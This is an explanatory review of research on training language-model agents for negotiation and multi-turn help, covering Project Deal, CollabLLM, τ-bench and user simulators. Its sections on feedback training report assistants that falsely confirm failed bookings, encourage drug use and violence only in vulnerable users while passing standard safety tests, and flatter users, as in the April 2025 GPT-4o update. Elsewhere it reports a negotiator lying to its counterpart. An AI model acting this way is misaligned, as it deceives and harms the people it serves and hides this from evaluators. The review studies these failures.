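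Tabacof and Joglekar trained each combination only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger two. The results therefore can't show how much of the pattern is due to size.

The 12B seller trained at the tripled rate also outscored both frontier models in the seller's role. The untrained 12B model had already scored 0.525, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504). Training added 0.076, which is most of the final lead.

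For the 12B and 31B models at the standard rate, about nine tenths of the seller's gain was the buyer's loss. At the tripled rate, the figure was about half, and the two sides' combined result rose. The larger models also learned to name terms in their opening message. The 31B model did so in 26% of negotiations before training and in 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. Such openings may pull the final contract towards the seller's demands, but the 4.5B model gained the most and opened this way only 21% of the time.

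Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training to test whether the skill carried over to a new subject. Only two of eight trained sellers improved detectably on these sales, though 128 negotiations per seller were too few to reveal small gains.

Errors in the testing program affected scores more than any of the training did. An early version deleted the seller's words before the buyer saw them and gave the seller half as many rounds as it had in training. Correcting these and other errors changed scores by up to 0.4, more than four times the largest gain in the study. All the published results come from the corrected program.

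### Three rewards compared

The table below shows the reward a seller would get in three studies if it made no formatting errors and didn't contradict itself. The third is the multi-buyer study by Liu and colleagues. A good deal gives the seller three quarters of the maximum that its reward counts. A bad deal is a sale below cost or, in Tabacof and Joglekar's game, the worst possible contract.

| Study | Good deal | Bad deal | No deal |
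|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | 0.75 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |

(The −0.35 is for a negotiation that runs out of rounds, which incurs the full penalty for length as well.)

Under GRPO, the order of the outcomes affects what Bergemann and colleagues' seller learns, but the 1.5 points it receives in every column do not. Only the reward for the seller with several buyers ranks walking away above a bad deal. Tabacof and Joglekar's reward ranks walking away last, which suits a game where every contract is acceptable. A seller trained on that reward would be badly prepared for a marketplace where a third of the sales have no price that both sides would accept.

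However, penalising failure does not guarantee more deals. At the standard learning rate, the smallest Gemma model's deal rate fell from 94% to 91%, while the contracts it closed became more favourable to it. These changes offset each other, so its score hardly changed. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, although their reward did not penalise failure.

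### Learning the opponent instead of the game

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, slightly more than the 0.037 it gained at the tripled rate, but the whole improvement came from one of the two test buyers. Against GPT-5.6-Terra it gained 0.112, and against Claude Sonnet 5 its score changed by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero.

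The seller had trained only with GPT models as buyers. It had apparently learned that such buyers tend to give way if it keeps refusing to concede, but this tactic did not work on Claude Sonnet 5. In the negotiations that failed, the seller repeated one kind of refusal in all twelve of its turns. Its writing had also deteriorated. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", nine in ten contained stray fragments of its formal commands, and some had blanks where it should have filled in details such as its specialty.

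This is opponent overfitting, which the average over both buyers concealed. Facebook's 2017 agents had the same problem when they moved from a yielding partner to people. The study used only one test buyer from each company, so it is unclear whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or to something narrower that GPT-5.6-Terra shares with the training buyers.

Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent because the same behaviour then keeps earning the same reward, and because two models that learn together can settle into useless habits. They accepted the risk that their models would adapt to GPT-4.1 specifically, and a test against o3-mini showed no sign of this. However, reinforcement learning had left the models no better than before training, so there was little improvement to lose against a new opponent.

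### One seller and several buyers

In the multi-buyer study, Liu and colleagues trained a seller with 30 billion parameters to bargain with three copies of their earlier buyer in separate, private conversations. The seller could send seven messages, with at most three to any one buyer, so it had to choose whom to pursue. One buyer could pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80% and another 100–115%, in random order. Every opening bid was between 25% and 30% of the list price, so the seller could not tell from the bids who had the most money.

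The seller learned in stages. At first it offered or accepted a price below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but within 12 updates it had almost stopped doing so. Its deal rate then rose, though its prices were barely above cost. At about the 30th of 72 updates, it began to hold out for much higher prices, and the share of its deals that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%.

On new products, the trained seller had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, the best of twelve models without this training. The trained seller sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals. GPT-5.1 did so in only 38%, barely better than chance, because it contacted more buyers but had difficulty using what it learned from them.

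The set-up helped the trained seller because there was always exactly one buyer who could pay the list price. The seller could reliably find that buyer by demanding it from each one in turn.

Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test with five buyers, whose budgets ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price. In about a third of these markets, nobody can pay the full price. The trained seller's deal rate fell from 83% to 71%, while GPT-5.1 closed 95%. The trained seller still earned more overall, 0.54 to 0.40, because it got much better prices, but its lead shrank considerably.

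The buyers in this test chose their own opening bids, and the highest bid came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. A seller that always chose the highest bidder would therefore have found the richest buyer nearly as often as the trained seller, which did so in 71% of its deals. The five buyers were also the same model saved at different points in one training run. The test is therefore better evidence of how the seller handles a changed market than of how it handles unfamiliar buyers.

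### When both sides learn

A fixed opponent never learns to resist a trick. Training both sides together solves that, but each can then learn to be greedy. The coin game that Piche and colleagues used shows why. In each round, ten coins are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other, with the roles assigned at random. If the players claim more than ten coins in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their claims, so a player can get a larger share by claiming more.

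A fair player claims all the coins when they are worth more to it and none otherwise. A greedy player always claims all ten. The rules give these average points per round:

| Player's own style | Against a fair player | Against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 50 | 25 |
| Greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Greed always gives a player 2.5 more points and the other player 25 fewer. GRPO trains each player to raise only its own reward, so it reinforces greed despite the other player's larger loss. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way averaged exactly 27.5 points with each other. Players could in principle have kept each other fair, because the game lasts many rounds and both players' claims are revealed after each one, but the agents did not learn to do this through ordinary training.

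The tendency is much older than language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites a 1996 study in which Sandholm and Crites found that simple learning programs settled on betraying each other every time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where both would have done better by cooperating. All the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that Piche and colleagues tested ended up greedy, even though language models have absorbed human ideas of fairness and some of these started out fairly cooperative.

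The opponent also influenced whether agents lied. Agents that learned together in the coin game told the truth about which of them valued the coins more, but then claimed all the coins. Lying presumably gained them little, because their partner would claim everything regardless of what it was told. The model that falsely claimed scissors beat rock had trained against a fixed, trusting opponent.

Agents rewarded for both players' combined points averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum, but against greedy agents they got 17.5 while their opponents got 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which also reinforces moves that help the other player when the learner has been doing well, were more robust. They averaged 41.6 points with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy agents, by 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to beat a fixed Advantage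 Alignment agent, the new model learned to cooperate, because the fixed agent's retaliation left greedy play with no advantage.

The method is still fragile. The learner has to practise against older versions of itself as well as the current one. When Piche and colleagues left out the older versions, agents in one of the three games became greedy again. They also tried the method on Olmo 3, a model outside the Qwen family, using the same settings as for Qwen. All three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

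An agent that keeps learning can also be influenced by its counterpart. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, a method for training one language-model agent to influence how another learns. According to Piche and colleagues, agents trained this way can steer their opponents into exploitable patterns of play in repeated games. If a company regularly retrained its negotiating agent on recent deals, its counterparts could influence the agent in a similar way.

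## Assistants trained on whole conversations

The negotiating agents described so far trained on a score that a program could compute from the outcome. When the other party is the user, there is often no such score. Unlike a seller, a user wants the assistant to succeed, but often can't say at the start what would count as success.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user, but training an assistant on separate replies can discourage it from asking. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix this by scoring each reply on how it affects the rest of the conversation.

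### Scoring a reply by what follows it

For a reply *m* at turn *j*, CollabLLM's "multiturn-aware reward" is:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *t* is the conversation up to and including the reply, *f* is one way it might continue, *g* is the user's goal and *R*\* is a score for the whole conversation. The continuations come from a user simulator, the language model GPT-4o-mini instructed to play a user with the goal *g*. It continues the conversation for a few turns, and the program averages the scores of the different continuations. Facebook's 2017 agents used similar simulations to choose their messages, whereas CollabLLM needs them only during training.

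The score for a whole conversation has three parts:

$$R^* = S(\text{result}, \text{reference}) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first compares the final product with a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The second penalizes length, because users have to read and write the text. The third is an AI judge's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

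Suppose a user asks for a wedding speech without saying whether they are the best man or the bride's mother. The assistant can guess and write a draft, or ask first. A judge that sees only the next reply might give the draft 0.8 and the question 0.4. Two invented continuations for each reply give a different ranking:

| First reply | What happens next | Result | Length | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
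| Draft | The guess was right | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Draft | The guess was wrong, two rewrites | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Question | Clear answer | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Question | Vague answer, one rewrite | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The draft averages 0.8 and the question 1.3, so training now favours the question. Without the judge's rating, the question would average 0.5, and drafting would score higher whenever the guess was right more than two thirds of the time. The rating makes asking score higher even if the guess is always right. A generous reward for interactivity can therefore teach an assistant to ask unnecessary questions.

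Wu and colleagues describe a real case in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked how the user wanted the text split, and its final code passed every test. A judge of single replies preferred the first response, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the second.

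### Tests with simulated users and with people

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in several ways. The table shows the version trained with online DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model). The "prompted" model is the same model without this training, instructed to ask questions.

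| Task with a simulated user | Untrained | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article (similarity to the original, %) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed, %) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics (correct answers, %) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the prompted model; the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 percentage points. Ratings for interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training reward had also included an interactivity rating. The best evidence that looking ahead helps comes from the article task, where models trained on simulated continuations did better than models trained on the immediate effects of a reply, even when both rewards had the same components.

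On a separate set of questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%.

In the human study, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with the untrained, prompted or trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and one user of the trained model had to repeat information. No group worked with a model trained on single replies, so the study can't separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of further training of any kind.

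### Which reply deserves the credit?

Simulating several futures for every candidate reply takes a lot of computation. Instead, a second model, called a critic, can learn to estimate how much each reply contributed to the outcome. ArCHer, a 2024 method, trained a critic to predict the eventual reward. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave its critic the right answer, which the assistant can't see.

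In the main test, the assistant has to write a Python function from a vague description. It can ask questions for up to ten rounds to a simulated user, who sees the reference code and answers in plain words. The reward is 1 if the finished function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise, with no reward along the way.

The critic learns from pairs of past conversations about the same task, one of which ended better than the other. Its score for a reply *a* of *L* tokens is:

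$$A(o,a,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid o, a^{<l}, c)}$$

Here, *o* is the transcript so far and *c* is the reference code. The numerator is the probability the critic gives each token of the reply, and the denominator is the probability from a frozen copy of the critic's starting model. Training adjusts the critic until the scores in the better conversation have a higher total than those in the worse one. The assistant then drafts 16 replies at each point in the old transcripts, the critic ranks them, and the assistant learns to prefer a reply from the top half to one from the bottom half.

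Suppose the reference function rounds prices to the nearest five cents and the description omits this. A critic with access to the code has reason to rate the question "How should I round?" highly, but the transcript alone doesn't show whether rounding matters.

Llama-3.1-8B completed 22.4% of the programming tasks before training. It reached 34.4% with a method that compares whole conversations and has no critic, and 40.4% with SWEET-RL, which equalled GPT-4o. When the researchers hid the reference code from SWEET-RL's critic, the result fell to 31.2%, lower than with no critic. The method therefore suits tasks with a known answer, unlike writing a wedding speech. Without the division by *L*, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter, and it completed only 3.6% of the tasks.

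Later methods try to work without a reference. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, derive a reward for each turn from final outcomes and report better training in mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation. *VETTA* (2026) estimates both which replies helped and which tokens within a reply mattered. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, TARL, which has a language model judge every turn, improved on strong alternatives on τ-bench, a customer-service test.

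### Customer service under a company's rules

A customer-service agent talks to the customer but acts for the company, and the customer may want a refund that the company doesn't allow. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in this situation. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy to follow and software tools that read and change the company's database.

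The original test has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. An agent that gives a forbidden refund therefore fails, even if the refund pleases the customer.

Yao and colleagues also measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

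Scores have since risen so far that the test has had to be made harder. In one successor, the customer must also take steps to repair a telephone service, and the agent has to guide them. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* in late November 2026 was 99.1%, which leaves almost no room to distinguish the leading models.

In 2026, the customer-service company Sierra added a bank with 698 internal documents to its benchmark series with *τ³-Bench*. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit in the correct order. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led at launch with about 25%, and performance reached only 40% even when agents were given exactly the right documents. At the beginning of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6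 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These are general-purpose models, so the scores don't show what reinforcement learning on such tasks would add.

Some older scores are unreliable because the answer keys were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory policies, so an agent could fail one of these tasks by doing the right thing. Sierra has since corrected many of these tasks.

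### How simulated users differ from people

Even when a benchmark's answer key is correct, its simulated customers may not behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give their details all at once, whereas a person might start with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah".

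The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The tasks were easier with most general-purpose simulators than with people. The human participants were role-playing, and customers with their own money at stake might have made the tasks even harder.

People also disagreed with the automatic score. They rated the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong. The program had faulty answer keys and couldn't distinguish a correct refusal from a failed task. A customer can't see the database and may be pleased with an agent that broke the rules.

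Unrealistic users can also spoil an assistant's training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a general-purpose model with instructions to act like a user, as in CollabLLM. Another started from the same model but had learned to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In writing tasks with 283 people, the researchers then compared the assistants side by side:

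| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with imitator vs. untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with imitator vs. trained with role-player | 57.3% |

Training against the role-player raised the assistant's score with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but led to no measurable improvement with people. The result is much like that of the negotiators that did well only against the opponent they had trained with. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't help significantly, but using a larger imitator did.

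These results cast doubt on CollabLLM's method but don't overturn its human study, which found a benefit from training with a simulated user. Suh and colleagues followed a similar procedure with people, but used a smaller model and a different reward. CollabLLM's reward compared the final document with a real article, which may have limited how far the assistant could adapt to the simulated user's habits.

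Imitating real users isn't always enough either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested UserLM, another model trained on WildChat users, and found that on τ-bench it resembled people less than most general-purpose simulators did. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions. Besides writing like a person, as in a casual chat, a simulated τ-bench customer must remember an order number and stick to a particular request.

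*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) taught simulators to estimate satisfaction as well as write messages, and the assistants trained with them scored highest on a test built from real conversations. *Not Every User Says It All* (October 2026) trained retail agents with either a smaller or a larger simulator. Halfway through training, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but this pattern had disappeared by the end. The study used one run per simulator and 34 test tasks, so the result is mainly a reason not to judge a simulator by its size.

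### When approval is the reward

If a simulator can't replace users, a developer could use feedback from the users themselves. Chat products already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing and come from the people the assistant is meant to help. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what might happen if a developer trained an assistant on these ratings.

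The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and rated its behaviour. The researchers then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in certain situations, for example by approving when the assistant encouraged them to take drugs.

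In the booking setting, the booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users gave the assistant poor ratings when it admitted the problem. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use in users who wanted that encouragement.

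Few real users would reward that, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% were open to manipulation, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and harm only them. This let it please the 2% without losing approval from the rest. The descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible, but the effect remained when the researchers removed that hint and left other differences in place.

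The remedies had mixed results:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant switched to discouraging the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, and the filter had trouble recognising that as harmful.

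Standard tests often missed the damage even without these remedies. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no worse than the original's. A test without vulnerable users, or something like them, doesn't trigger the harmful behavior.

This assistant misled the user it was supposed to serve, whereas the buyer in the cologne negotiation misled a counterpart and saved its principal money. The cause was the source of the feedback rather than the length of the conversations, which lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm didn't grow significantly.

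The study used only simulated users, which were built to be exploitable. It therefore shows what this training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed these problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

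OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse by favouring agreeable replies.

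The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. A small group of trial users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results look good. Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it intended.

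This fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, though OpenAI used user ratings as only one of several rewards. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only the ratings.

Newer research suggests that ratings are at most part of the cause of sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before RLHF. It also describes a 2025 test in which 11 models took whichever side the user presented as their own in 48% of moral conflicts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several openly documented models through every stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly during pre-training on general text and supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, before the models learned from anyone's preferences.

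Pre-training alone can't easily explain why GPT-4o changed so suddenly between two versions. But OpenAI's updates also repeat the fine-tuning on sample answers, so that stage may have contributed to the April episode along with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

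## Claude agents trading for Anthropic employees, 2025 and 2026

Users' ratings can improve an agent only if the users can tell good results from bad ones, which is hard when someone else negotiated the price out of their sight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran two experiments in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings on their behalf. In Project Deal, in December 2025, the agents bought and sold for money. In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, they exchanged books.

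The agents in both experiments were general-purpose models given written instructions, and Anthropic had not trained them specifically to bargain. The results are therefore evidence about letting an ordinary model trade on a person's behalf, and much weaker evidence about agents like the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to maximise its savings.

### Four markets at once

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100, and afterwards the company gave them a gift card for that amount plus their sales and minus their purchases. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Each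 person's answers became their agent's instructions.

The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging system. A program cycled through them at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, the agents could not consult the people they represented, and nobody had to approve a deal. (Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.)

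In one negotiation, Rowan's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. The agent of a colleague, Celine, offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. Rowan's agent proposed $55, Celine's suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. The buyer's agent had announced what looks like its reservation price before anyone made an offer, and the seller's agent didn't use it. A seller's agent trained to maximize its own surplus would probably have held out for more.

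Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterwards. Participants could watch two of the markets on Slack but did not know which one was real or that the models differed. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

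### What the stronger model was worth

Someone selling a good snowboard will do better than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls, whichever model represents them. To control for such differences, Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. It also compared prices for the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
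|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, Opus's advantages in prices and in the number of deals are significant, and the other two effects are not.

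The average item sold for about $20, so the price effects were 12 or 13% of a typical sale. Across the four markets, people averaged 5.7 deals each, so the difference was roughly $15 per person for the week.

The gap was much larger for some items. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after letting several buyers bid against each other, while Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Haiku sold Celine's folding bike to Rowan for $38, while Opus got $65 for it.

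Models were assigned to people at random, but agents were not paired with each other at random. An Opus agent may have found a buyer willing to pay more for the same ruby, and Anthropic acknowledges that its price estimates could be too high for this reason. But finding such a buyer is part of the agent's job, so the estimates are too high only if they are taken to measure haggling alone.

The seller's gain and the buyer's gain also nearly cancel. If the two effects add up, two Opus agents would settle on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. Everyone then has a reason to pay for the better model, but if everyone does, prices barely change.

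The extra deals could be a real gain, since a trade that would not have happened otherwise can leave both sides better off. But an item can be sold only once, so Opus agents may have made some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Comparing people within the same market can't separate these possibilities.

Such an arms race favours whoever can afford it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality. OpenAI already restricts its personal agents to subscribers on two of its paid ChatGPT plans, according to the French technology site Clubic. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports comments that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School made to the Financial Times. She said agents could bring negotiating skill to people who could never pay for a representative, or widen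 the gap if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources.

### Asking for a tough negotiator

One participant told the interviewer to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the other traders were colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

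Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for those asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

Anthropic's finding doesn't rule out an effect of instructions. Items from aggressive sellers were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, close to the 6.6-point estimate for Opus, and neither estimate is statistically significant. People also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways, such as in what they were selling. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect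 how well their agents perform.

The agents probably didn't ignore their instructions. Rowan's agent kept up its cowboy act even when selling a toy dog. Another participant, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it bought nineteen ping-pong balls for $3. Asking the agents to be tough may have changed their tone more than their offers, which would leave prices about the same.

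### Worse deals with the same ratings

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets, still without revealing which one was real, and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus set higher and 11 ranked the Haiku set higher.

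Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The survey fits that conclusion but is too small to establish it. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The satisfaction ratings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to an advantage for Opus of about 0.7 points. The fairness scale has a different party at each end, so an average near 4 can also come from ratings that lean in opposite directions and cancel out.

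Some people may have noticed and not minded, because they stood to lose only about $15 and a couple of deals in a market for things they were happy to part with.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, the complexity scientist Baronchelli (2026) attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That explanation fits ordinary commerce better than Project Deal, whose participants saw the results of all four markets when they ranked them. Even then, eleven of 28 people preferred the weaker agent's results, so someone who sees only one result has little chance of spotting a bad one.

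If a company trained its negotiating agents on customer satisfaction, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o, ratings like those in Project Deal would hardly reward Opus for its better prices. A reward based on surplus would reflect every dollar, but calculating it requires the principal's true reservation price, and an agent acting for a real person has only what that person said in the interview.

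One safeguard is to have people approve each deal before it becomes final. This helps less if they don't judge the deal independently, and a later Anthropic study gives some reason to doubt that they would. *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, reports that 50 professional data analysts worked with a Claude agent and made four choices between two defensible methods. A coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone. According to the article's title, the analysts made the choice the agent was pushing them toward in 86% of cases.

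The analysts chose the method the agent preferred 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without its influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% said the arguments came from the agent. The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary agent would probably sway people less. Choosing a statistical method is also quite different from approving a sale. Still, a person who approves an agent's recommendation may mostly be agreeing with the agent's reasons for it.

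### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent onto an open trading floor. The agents pitched their books, haggled and made swaps with one another. Clubic reports that 201 people took part. Each agent's only task was to get a book its person would enjoy, rather than a good price.

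To measure how well the agents understood people, Anthropic asked each participant to rank ten books by interest and compared this with the agent's own ranking. Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent matched its person on a pair if both ranked the same book higher. The agents matched on 61% of the pairs, or about 27 of the 45, compared with the half expected from guessing.

Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents were still wrong about nearly two pairs in five. A perfect match is probably impossible for anyone, since people might rank books they haven't read differently a second time.

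Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everybody went home with a book. The researchers assigned these instructions, whereas participants in Project Deal had chosen their own.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The people and the books stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the runs must come from what the researchers changed. Project Deal had only four markets, which makes luck harder to rule out.

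The results are scores from 0 to 1, which Clubic says are based on Claude's ranking of the books. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, and agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. If a list of ten books were scored evenly from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom, neighbouring places would be 0.11 apart. Opus's advantage over Haiku would then be about one place, and the advantage of ruthlessness about a fifth of a place.

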